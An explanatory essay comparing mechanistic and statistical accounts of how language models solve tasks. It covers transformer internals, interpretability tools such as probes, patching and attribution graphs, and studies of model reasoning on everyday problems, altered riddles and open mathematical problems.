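# Mechanistic and statistical accounts of how language models solve tasks

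## How a language model computes an answer, and what the two accounts claim

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which dates from 2017. Developers train the network on trillions of words of text. The training program compares the network's probabilities with the word that follows, then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make that word slightly more probable. After training, the network can answer questions, do sums and write programs. No one wrote the rules it uses for these tasks, and they can't be read directly from the weights.

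Researchers disagree about what those rules are. A model that answers correctly may have matched the question against patterns from its training text, or it may have computed the answer using internal structure that mirrors the problem. The difference matters most for questions unlike anything in the training text, where computation may work even if pattern matching fails. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which process a model uses by examining and changing the network's internals.

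### One prompt through a transformer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin".

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. The network looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and incorporates the token's position in the sequence. At this stage, "Dallas" has the same embedding whatever words surround it. Each position in the text then has its own list of numbers, which each layer updates. Researchers call this list the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and position are the activations there. A representation is the pattern of activations the network uses to encode something.

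Each layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Both read the residual stream and add their result back into it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for inspecting networks, write the update in a form that, leaving out a rescaling step, comes to this for a vector h:

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

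At any depth, the vector equals the original embedding plus the sum of the outputs of all earlier parts. This makes it feasible for researchers to inspect what each part contributed.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention module contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector q at the current position, and a key vector k and a value vector v at the current position and every earlier one. It scores each position by q · k / √d, where d is the number of entries in q and k. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds the weighted sum of the values to the current position's stream. The Dallas prompt requires this step because the network makes its prediction at the last token, "is", whose embedding contains no information about Dallas or capitals. Heads have to bring that information in from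 earlier positions.

The MLP works on each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ maps the vector h to many more dimensions, the function σ suppresses weak signals, and W₂ brings the result back to the original size. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare this to a switchboard for facts. If the incoming vector points strongly in the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, the learned weights can add the direction for San Francisco. An MLP could likewise add "Texas" at the position of "Dallas", for an attention head to carry forward, but it takes an experiment to find out whether one does.

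After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The software picks a token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts another pass. A one-token answer such as "Austin" therefore takes one forward pass, while a page of text takes hundreds.

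### Two accounts of the same answer

A statistical account explains a model's answers as the result of matching the input against stored regularities from its training text. The simplest version treats the model as a giant n-gram model, a program that counts which word most often follows a given sequence of n − 1 words. Beckmann and Queloz, who reject this view as a full explanation, give the example of counting how often "The best pet is a" is followed by "dog" and how often by "cat". On this account, "Austin" gets a high score for the Dallas prompt because "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" often appear together in text about Texas, without the model ever identifying the state.

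*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tests this idea by comparing a transformer's predictions with those of sets of rules built from n-gram statistics of the training data. The rules and the transformer picked the same most likely next token in 79% of cases on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and in 68% on Wikipedia. Such rules therefore describe a large share of ordinary predictions, but this agreement doesn't show how the network arrives at its predictions.

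A mechanistic account explains a model's answers by the internal parts that produce them and how those parts interact. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) takes this idea from the philosophy of science, where a mechanistic explanation has to identify a system's components, their causal interactions and their organisation. A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out one identifiable computation. For the Dallas prompt, a circuit might contain something that responds to "Dallas" and activates "Texas", and something else that combines "Texas" with "capital". This proposal implies, as the bare statistical account does not, that replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the network should change the answer to "Sacramento".

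Developers train a language model to predict the next token, but that goal does not specify the method the network learns for meeting it. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argues that reducing the models to next-token prediction underrates them. Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for describing a system as doing next-token prediction, or matrix multiplication, and treating the description as if it ruled out some capacity. The training goal does not show that models reason either, since a model can reach a low error rate while memorising a great deal.

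*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) shows that the same training goal can lead to different methods. Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences of ten possible symbols. Each training sequence came from one of a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The architecture and goal stayed the same, but the network learned one of four methods, depending on the number of chains and the length of training. It either memorised the training chains or generalised to new ones, and in each case it used the frequencies of either single symbols or neighbouring pairs.

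Gibson and colleagues then traced the circuits by replacing the signal along each internal connection with its average value and measuring how much the output changed. In the network that generalised from pairs, the first attention layer picked up the preceding symbol. The second found earlier occurrences of the current symbol and read out the symbols that had followed them, an arrangement known as an induction circuit. The network that memorised from pairs pooled information over the whole sequence to represent which training chain it came from, then used that representation to retrieve the chain's stored probabilities. It did well on new sequences from familiar chains and failed on unfamiliar chains. In an intermediate range, the network first generalised, then switched to memorising with more training. These are toy networks, far simpler than commercial models, but they are enough to provide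 a counterexample to inferring a network's method from its goal.

### Why the accounts are not strict opposites

An explanation of a model's answer can be both statistical and mechanistic, because a lookup table is also a mechanism. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, a 2025 paper on how predictions change during training, reviews evidence of neurons that respond to a small number of specific n-grams. An explanation that cites such a neuron is statistical because the neuron stores a pattern, and mechanistic because the neuron is an internal part with a causal role.

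*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) considers a lookup table that lists every possible conversation history up to some length, with a suitable reply next to each. The table is logically possible because it is finite, but its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so it would not fit inside the observable universe. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are already about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens. No real model can store an answer to each, so every model must treat many different inputs alike. The two accounts disagree about whether a model groups inputs by surface resemblance to training text or by something closer to the structure of the problem.

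Structured computation can also be described statistically. Gibson and colleagues identified their four methods by comparing the network's output with four ideal statistical predictors, and each circuit reproduced one of them. The structure can also come from statistics. In the activations of language models, the twelve months lie on a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a symmetry in text, where how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. The researchers proved that this symmetry produces the circle in simpler word-embedding models, and found that the predictions also fit large language models. The circle survived even when they removed every sentence in which two months occur together. So a critic who says a network is only using statistics and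 a defender who says it contains a map may both be right.

It is therefore more useful to ask which mechanism produced a given answer, and how far that mechanism works beyond the training examples that shaped it, than to ask whether the model uses patterns or a mechanism. The claim that a model "just knows the patterns" can mean several things, which need different tests.

### Three places where reasoning might be

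Suppose that a model does reach some answers through intermediate results. There are three places to look for them.

The intermediate steps of a computation are most visible when the model writes them out. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it may write that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin before it answers. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Each written token becomes input to the next pass, so every layer can use an early result from then on. The steps could also happen across the layers of a single forward pass, with "Texas" appearing partway through the network and "Austin" in a later layer, and nothing written down. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps can follow one another in a single pass. Finally, the computation could depend on how representations are arranged relative to one another in activation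 space. If months lie on a circle, the model could count forward from one month to another by moving around it.

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, found an arrangement of this kind for reasoning. Passages in which a model formulates a problem, breaks down a goal or draws a deduction occupy distinguishable regions of activation space, most clearly in the middle layers, and neither vocabulary nor position in the text accounts for the separation. When they blocked attention to the preceding reasoning, the arrangement at the start of a passage changed. This is evidence that the preceding reasoning helps shape the arrangement, but it doesn't show whether the arrangement affects the answer.

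The computation can happen in more than one of these places, and many experiments disturb more than one. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) compares three hypotheses. If the reasoning is in the written text, altering a written step should change the answer more reliably than any other intervention. If it is in the path of the hidden activations, which includes both the layers and their arrangement, the activations should often determine the result before the model writes it, and changing them should change the answer even where the text is missing or misleading. The sceptical alternative is that only the amount of computation matters, in which case using the same amount in other ways should bring most of the same gain. Wang takes the hidden activations as the best default, but concedes that most studies change text, activations and computation together and so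 cannot by themselves show which hypothesis is right.

### The tools

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply the activations by learned weights and add a constant to make their prediction. For example, linear probes can recover a city's latitude and longitude from the activations its name produces.

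Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that each respond to one recognisable property. To find them, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations through a much wider layer of its own. A penalty during training keeps nearly all the units in the wide layer close to zero, and the few that are active on a given text often each correspond to a single recognisable property. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images.

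Researchers use other tools to intervene, changing the activations and watching the output. Ablation removes a component or sets it to an average value. When researchers ablated the induction heads in a small model that had only attention layers, the model became worse at picking up patterns from the prompt. Activation patching swaps activations between two runs. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher records the activations on "The capital of France is", then runs "The capital of Germany is" with one component's activation replaced by the recorded one. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Berlin", the component carries information that helps to determine the answer. Steering pushes the activations along a chosen direction, typically by adding a multiple of it. When researchers held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet answered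 a question about its physical form by saying that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others as a model produced a particular output. To draw one for the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model that uses 30 million sparse features in place of the MLP neurons. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features promoted "Austin". The replacement model only approximates the original, so the graph is a hypothesis, which the team tested on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote naming a capital made it give an output that wasn't a capital. When the team suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland,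 the model answered "Sacramento".

If the model had only stored the whole sentence, there would have been no "Texas" to swap. But the graph also contained a direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is one of several limits on what these tools can establish.

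### Information present and information used

A probe can show that information is present in a language model's activations, but only an intervention tests whether the network uses it. The interpretation of most evidence about language models depends on this distinction. In Millière and Buckner's analogy, someone throws block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond does anything with the word. They hold that an activation pattern represents something only if it carries the information, affects behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can be wrong. Ordinary probing tests only the first requirement.

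*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that probes can recover information from activations that don't affect a model's answer, and can do poorly on activations that do. Huang and Chang trained a twelve-layer image transformer to count up to ten objects. They patched activations between images with different numbers of objects, and separately trained probes to read the count. In the final layers, probes on the image patches that contained objects recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but patching those activations didn't change the prediction. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same image patches, but patching could change the answer from one to two, so a researcher relying only on probes would have picked the wrong layers.

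*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar split at the level of features. The study ranked sparse autoencoder features by their weight in a probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output far more often than ablating the same number of features that ranked high only by probe weight or were chosen at random.

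If an intervention removes some information from the network and the answer changes in the predicted way, that is good evidence that the network was using the information. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the network ignored it, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may have had a second copy or another route to the same result.

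## The view that models match statistical patterns

The statistical account is best known through the phrase "stochastic parrot". *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and two colleagues (2021), describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using probabilities of how the words combine, "without any reference to meaning".

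Bender and Gebru's main argument concerns the content of training text. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. The training data has only the forms, so on their view a model can't learn meanings from it, however much text it gets. They attribute the coherence people see in a model's output to the readers, who habitually form a picture of the writer's beliefs and intentions, even when there is no writer. They also pointed to comprehension tests. Language models of the time scored well on these, but other researchers had edited the questions to remove accidental cues, and Bender and Gebru took the results to show that the models had scored well without understanding.

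The linguist Emily Bender has kept to this view. In Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), Bender described the technology as recognizing patterns that come from its training data. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture in which Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". Models give correct answers far more often than guessing would, so the remark is false if it means that those answers are flukes. Bender may mean that nothing in the process is designed to make the output true. That fitted the models of 2021 better than current ones, which developers also train on whether their answers are right.

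The argument from form is about meaning and doesn't settle how a model gets from a question to an answer. A pocket calculator can add without access to meanings. Similarly, text alone was enough to produce the circle of months described above, a representation with the structure of the calendar, whether or not the network understands what a month is.

### A machine that talks from a table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that holds a sensible conversation purely by looking things up. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keeps those in which one party's replies all make sense. When someone types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person then types C, the machine searches for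 conversations that begin with A, B and C, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

This machine could reply sensibly to anything, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His brilliant play on both boards is no evidence that he is good at chess.

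Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He allows that Martians who thought quite differently from humans could be intelligent, and his argument requires only that at least one way of producing good answers doesn't count as intelligent. He admits that he can't say exactly what the machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of processing that may have to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes his conclusion, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour and not because of its internal processes. If so, the example gives no reason to examine those processes.

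No real language model could store such a table. Block also exempts machines that learn. He says that if engineers build a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence is its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to the parents. So the example doesn't show that language models are unintelligent. But pure storage could in principle produce a good conversation, so a good conversation alone can't establish how the speaker produced it.

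### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has a version of the statistical account that fits current models better. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, he called them "n-gram models on steroids" and "giant non-veridical memories", meaning memories that don't faithfully reproduce what was stored. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a 2026 Quanta Magazine essay, he calls the process "approximate retrieval" and places it between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. On this account, a model combines many items that resemble a request into a plausible result that may never have appeared before, whereas a database returns the stored item that matches the request.

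Kambhampati applies this to reasoning models, which are language models trained further to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The model receives a problem and writes some intermediate text followed by an answer, which a separate program checks. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make sequences ending in correct answers more likely, and typically nothing checks the intermediate text. The paper describes this as compiling the checker's signal into the model. The model's guesses improve because the training builds in the results of many past checks, but Kambhampati thinks the model usually hasn't learned the algorithm for the problem.

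On his account, the written steps work like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. They fill the context with words that make the right answer more likely to come up, and it matters little whether they form a valid argument. *Thinking to recall*, a paper by Google researchers (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026), partly fits this account. It reports that generating reasoning text helps models recall simple facts that need no step-by-step solution. One cause is priming, which is close to mumbling because the model first writes related facts that make the right one easier to produce. The other cause is that the model uses the extra tokens for further internal computation, which is harder to describe as retrieval.

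Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, defend a similar view on philosophical grounds. They argue that models have a "stochastic core" and only the appearance of reasoning, which comes from the reasoning in human writing. A model can propose an explanation of some evidence because people often write such explanations, but it doesn't test the explanation against the world unless someone connects it to another system that can. For example, they say that a model asked who first walked on the Moon answers "Neil Armstrong" because that is the most common continuation in its training text.

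Their view explains this example easily because many documents contain that sentence. But most long questions have never been written before, so they have no most common continuation. For those questions, calling the answer "the most likely continuation" doesn't describe how the model computes it. "Approximate retrieval" has a similar weakness. If retrieval can use any kind of similarity, including similarity in the structure of a problem, the account no longer rules out structured computation.

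### Three readings of "it just knows the patterns"

People who say that a model "just knows the patterns" may mean that it replays stored text, which is all Block's machine does. Such a model could correctly answer a question with no close match in its training text only by luck. Inspecting a model can show that it did not produce a particular answer this way, as swapping "Texas" for "California" did for the Dallas prompt. Models do replay some passages, but no real model could produce all its answers this way.

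Or they may mean that the model relies on shallow surface cues, such as the fact that "glass" and "breaks" often occur together. Such a model can answer new questions, but not reliably when the cues and the structure of the problem point to different answers. Researchers can refute this reading too by inspecting the network, if they find parts that respond to the structure and show that the answer depends on them. The result only covers the task they tested.

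The phrase can also mean that the model learned whatever it does from data. This reading excludes almost nothing except rules a programmer wrote by hand, and it doesn't describe the network's method. A network that had learned a perfect method for long division would still have learned it from data, so no inspection could refute this reading. Critics who start by attributing a model's behavior to replay or surface cues sometimes fall back on this reading when the model does something unexpected, but their opponents already accept it.

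Bender's parrot account lies somewhere between the replay and surface-cue readings. Kambhampati's retrieval account is closest to the surface-cue reading, at least where he predicts that models will fail on problems too far beyond their training examples.

### People and models on everyday problems

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested people and models on 433 short problems about everyday situations. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the solver chooses whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. Each of the eleven categories included problems that asked for the outcome of an event and problems that gave the outcome and asked for a missing part of the situation that led to it.

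The 142 participants got 64% of the compass problems right when the landmark was far away, like Chicago, and 58% when it was a nearby object, like a painting. A solver with a proper model of compass directions should find both kinds equally easy, since turning around moves neither landmark. Over all the problems, participants got 71% right, where guessing would give 50%. They also did badly when an event suggested an effect that it wouldn't have. For example, many chose "warmer" when told that the soup is on the table and that Ali turns on the stove.

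The researchers gave the same problems to 46 language models. Gemma-4-12b, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters, matched people best. For each of the 22 combinations of category and framing, the researchers compared human accuracy with the gap between the model's logits for the right and wrong answers. The correlation was 0.89, so the combinations that were harder for people tended to be harder for the model too. Within a category, the match was only moderate. Simple word statistics didn't account for the match, since models still predicted human accuracy after the researchers controlled for the frequency of three-word sequences and the predictions of GPT-2, an old and much weaker model.

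Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors either. Participants in a second group returned later in the session to the questions they had got wrong, and they tended to make the same mistake again and then defend it in writing. In a further test, the researchers changed only the object. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people answered that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% gave that answer when the object was stew. The stew answers may not be mistakes, because a person who turns on a stove near a stew is probably about to heat it. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, and they asked only which of two answers was more likely.

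They then looked for the cause inside the models, in the attention heads, which the paper in places calls neurons. For each problem they wrote three variants that changed the relation and therefore the answer, such as "south" for "north", and three that changed only the object, such as "mountain" for "painting". They patched one head at a time from the run on a variant into the run on the original problem, and measured the change in the logit gap:

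Δ = gap(original) − gap(original with the patched head)

They counted a head as content-sensitive if swapping the object changed the gap more than swapping the relation did, and as abstraction-sensitive if the reverse was true. They found both kinds, then ablated the heads in groups by setting their outputs to zero. In gemma-4-12b, removing even a few of the most content-sensitive heads made the model's answers much less like people's. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than removing heads at random. The same pattern appeared across the fifteen models they tested this way.

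Removing heads is an intervention, so it is better evidence than the correlation, but it doesn't quite show that the models ignore structure. The content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers. Even a network that solved the problem from its structure would need heads to carry "painting" and "Ali" forward, and removing those heads would damage every later step. The random heads came from anywhere in the network, so the comparison doesn't correct for depth. Also, the main measure was how closely the model resembled people, including in their errors. A head that helped the model get right what people get wrong would reduce that resemblance, so removing it would look harmless. Studdiford and Lupyan did find that removing content-sensitive heads hurt accuracy more than removing random ones, which partly answers this concern, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

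Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people match patterns too, and that anyone who denies that models "really reason" because of such errors would have to say the same of people. For example, people who can state the rule for even numbers still sometimes judge 798 to be odd. The researchers think this way of working suits everyday life, where the right answer often depends on the particular objects involved and an abstract rule would discard that information. They add that people can also step back and notice their mistakes, so they don't deny that people have abstract models of the world.

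The conclusion about people rests only on their behaviour, without ablations, and similar errors can come from different processes. Block considered a more extreme possibility, that people might turn out to work just like his lookup-table machine. He said he might then have to call the machine intelligent, but that psychology gives no reason to expect people to work that way. The pattern matching Studdiford and Lupyan describe is very different from a lookup table, since it draws on general knowledge at several levels of abstraction.

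The other complication is that the most accurate models resembled people less, because they avoided mistakes that people make. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had an accuracy of 0.90 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 0.87, both well above the human participants. The detailed evidence about content-sensitive heads comes from Gemma-4-12b, which had an accuracy of only 0.61. The researchers couldn't inspect the best models. They suggest, though nobody has tested it, that those models have learned, perhaps in later training, to form abstractions that suit the task, rather than becoming more abstract in general.

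### Riddles without the trick

People and models made the same mistakes in everyday problems, but they can also make opposite ones. For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected thirty riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

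Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right, compared with 50.5% of the real ones. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from a clever reinterpretation that the question didn't need.

The researchers also tested for memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they had memorised, but less likely to solve its altered version. This is evidence for replay as well as for surface cues, since the models seem to give the stored answer even when the question has changed.

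The test gave the models little chance to reason through the riddles, because none of them ran in a mode that writes out a long chain of thought and the prompt asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro still treated most of the altered riddles literally, although it too did worse on them. Fascendini and colleagues consider the defence that looking for a trick is sensible because riddle-like questions nearly always have one. They reply that a solver should check whether the particular question needs one.

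The two human comparisons are less contradictory than they look. A model has read the famous riddles many times and most people have not, so a riddle's wording prompts a stored answer from the model and a literal reading from the person. Models and people have both encountered many descriptions of people heating soup. Pattern matching would produce the same errors where their experience is shared and different errors where it isn't. This explanation is reasonable, but neither study tested it. Such failures are common, and *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys many that persist even in seemingly simple situations.

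### Famous open problems

Mathematics poses the hardest challenge to the statistical account. In 1946 Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved it, in one shot according to Quanta Magazine. AI systems settled other famous problems later that year.

No training text contained a disproof of the conjecture, so the model can't have copied one. Shallow cues don't explain the result much better. A cue can influence the choice between "warmer" and "colder", but a proof is a long argument that fails if any necessary step is wrong. Holders of the statistical view therefore need a stronger explanation. Kambhampati, who told Quanta "We are in wondrous times", doesn't dispute the result.

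One explanation, from Kambhampati and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, is that ordinary software often guides the model and checks its output. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on Lean, a program that verifies proofs. With a reliable checker, even a model that is rarely right can succeed. If each independent attempt has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of N attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.001 and N = 5,000, that is over 99%. The credit then belongs to the whole system, since the model only has to produce a good guess occasionally.

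Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, replies that the unit distance result didn't come about in this way. He told Quanta that the model worked without Lean and that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He also said that OpenAI had released the model's chain of thought. But the company released a summary, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model, so outsiders can't use it to study what the model wrote. Even the original text wouldn't show whether the written steps produced the answer.

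Kambhampati attributes the success of a model that works alone to its training. Machines can check answers in mathematics and programming, so developers can reward a model for correct results on huge numbers of problems. The model learns what successful steps look like and combines similar ones. Mitchell compares this to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which makes very complex statistical associations that work but that nobody can spell out. Mitchell's research group found that reasoning models could do well on a set of visual puzzles by using surface-level shortcuts. Such a shortcut may fail on the next problem without warning, so Mitchell wants models to get the right answer for the right reason. Bubeck thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do.

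Researchers have the same disagreement about a 2025 Apple paper that called the reasoning of such models an "Illusion of Thinking". The Apple researchers reported that accuracy collapsed completely under surprisingly simple conditions. Kambhampati interprets this as the "inference horizon", the limit of how far a model can follow steps of the kind it was trained on. Bubeck says the results are wrong. He attributes them to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Apple did not make its researchers available to Quanta. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose lab published similar results, wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

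Rerunning the Apple tests on current models would show whether the collapse still happens, but not what caused it. A model that follows the correct algorithm and gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete a thousand steps without error only about 37% of the time, and five thousand steps less than 1% of the time. Its results would look much like those of a model that has run out of familiar examples. If current models no longer collapse on these tests, they may have learned the algorithm, or training may have enabled them to complete more steps before failing.

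Success is ambiguous in the same way. In the 1990s many people found it hard to imagine that brute-force search could beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but it did. A result can rule out methods too weak to have produced it, as the unit distance disproof rules out replay, but it doesn't show which of the stronger methods the model used. The model may have recombined known techniques that resembled what the problem needed, or it may have represented the problem and worked through its consequences. Human mathematicians do a good deal of both. Telling these apart would require intervening on the model's activations while it works, which researchers outside OpenAI can't do because the company keeps the model's inner workings secret.

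## The view that reasoning lies in internal structure

Some researchers who intervene on models' internals have concluded that a language model can reason within a single forward pass, without writing out any steps. On their view, intermediate results form in the activations, and later layers combine them into the answer. These researchers work on models with open weights or, at Anthropic, on the company's own models.

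Researchers can look for such reasoning without examining a model's internals by preventing it from writing out intermediate steps. In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) gave 18 models 4,000 problems in which the model had to show its answer through the language of its reply. In one problem, the model had to do an unrelated task in a foreign language if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if 2 + 5 is greater. It therefore had to compare the sums before writing its first word. GPT-4.5, the best of the models they tried in early 2025, chose correctly about 75% of the time.

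The right choice was always the foreign language, so a model could also score well by treating this kind of prompt as a cue to switch languages. Hagendorff and Fabi ran a smaller version in which English was the right choice, and the models averaged 86.5%. A model relying on that cue would have failed this version, but one that never left English would have scored 100%. Hagendorff and Fabi acknowledge that they can't tell when a model is using a heuristic, which is a reason to examine models' internal computations.

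### Understanding as a grasp of connections

Beckmann and Queloz give this view a philosophical basis. They start from the premise that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, an idea they trace to Wittgenstein and to more recent work on knowledge. Someone who has memorised a list of facts may still not understand them without seeing how they are connected. Beckmann and Queloz then look for structures inside language models that make such connections, and sort them into three tiers.

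The lowest tier is conceptual understanding. A model has it when one feature unites the many ways a thing can appear, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. To count as a concept of the bridge, a feature should activate most strongly only when the text or image involves the bridge, and the model should use it to produce its output. Other features are more abstract, such as one in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes.

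Beckmann and Queloz next describe state-of-the-world understanding, in which a model connects features to form facts. It may link "Marie Curie" to "physicist", for example, through weights in its MLPs. These links stay the same after training, but a model can also track a changing situation. Their example is a small network that learned to play legal moves in the board game Othello and whose activations encode the current state of the board.

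The highest tier is principled understanding, where one procedure replaces many stored cases. Their main example is a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around after 112 like the hours on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found a compact circuit that computed the sums. By disabling either this circuit or everything else at different points in training, they tracked how the circuit formed and gradually replaced memorisation.

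A critic could accept the lower two tiers and still call the process retrieval. A weight that links "Golden Gate Bridge" to "San Francisco" is much like an entry in a lookup table, except that its key is a concept, so a single entry covers every phrasing and language that activates the concept. Principled understanding is harder to describe as retrieval, because the addition circuit correctly solves problems that were not in the network's training data. But that example comes from a toy network trained on a single task.

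One could also dispute the premise. Bender would presumably reply that connections among features are still connections among forms, and that none of them connects a word to the thing it refers to. That dispute is about what "understanding" means. However it is resolved, experiments can test whether the model computes an answer through these structures.

Beckmann and Queloz concede that cruder mechanisms work alongside the better ones. They call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, because training does little to limit how many it develops and many of them run in parallel. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses at least two pathways when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. The words "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of sports in general, while the name raises the score of "basketball". The model adds two numbers in a similar way, by combining partial results.

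The mechanisms can also conflict. Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form of a syllogism correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the syllogism's content can overwhelm this circuit. For example, a model is less likely to accept a valid argument if one of its premises is "All vegetations are institutions". So even if a model contains a circuit that reasons correctly, researchers have to trace a given answer to show that the circuit produced it.

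### From Dallas to Austin

*Layer-Order Inversion*, a 2026 paper on multi-step recall, sets out the problem formally. It treats each relation as a function that takes one entity to another. If r₀ is "the state containing" and r₁ is "the capital of", the Dallas question requires two steps, or hops:

r₀(Dallas) = Texas, and then r₁(Texas) = Austin

Texas is called the bridge entity. A model could apply r₀ and then r₁, or it could store the combined relation r₁ ∘ r₀, which maps Dallas directly to Austin. Both give the same answer, and it remains unclear in general which method language models use.

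Lindsey and colleagues found both in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To make the attribution graph readable, they sorted its features by hand into groups with related meanings. On the two-step route through "Texas", the "capital" group activates a separate set of features that promote the names of capitals in general. These features and the "Texas" group then both activate features that promote the word "Austin".

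The researchers tested this by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation and measuring the effect on the others. When they inhibited "Dallas", the "Texas" features and the features for saying "Austin" became weaker, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they inhibited "capital", the features for naming a capital became weaker and "Texas" hardly changed. The network therefore processed the place and the kind of answer separately before combining them.

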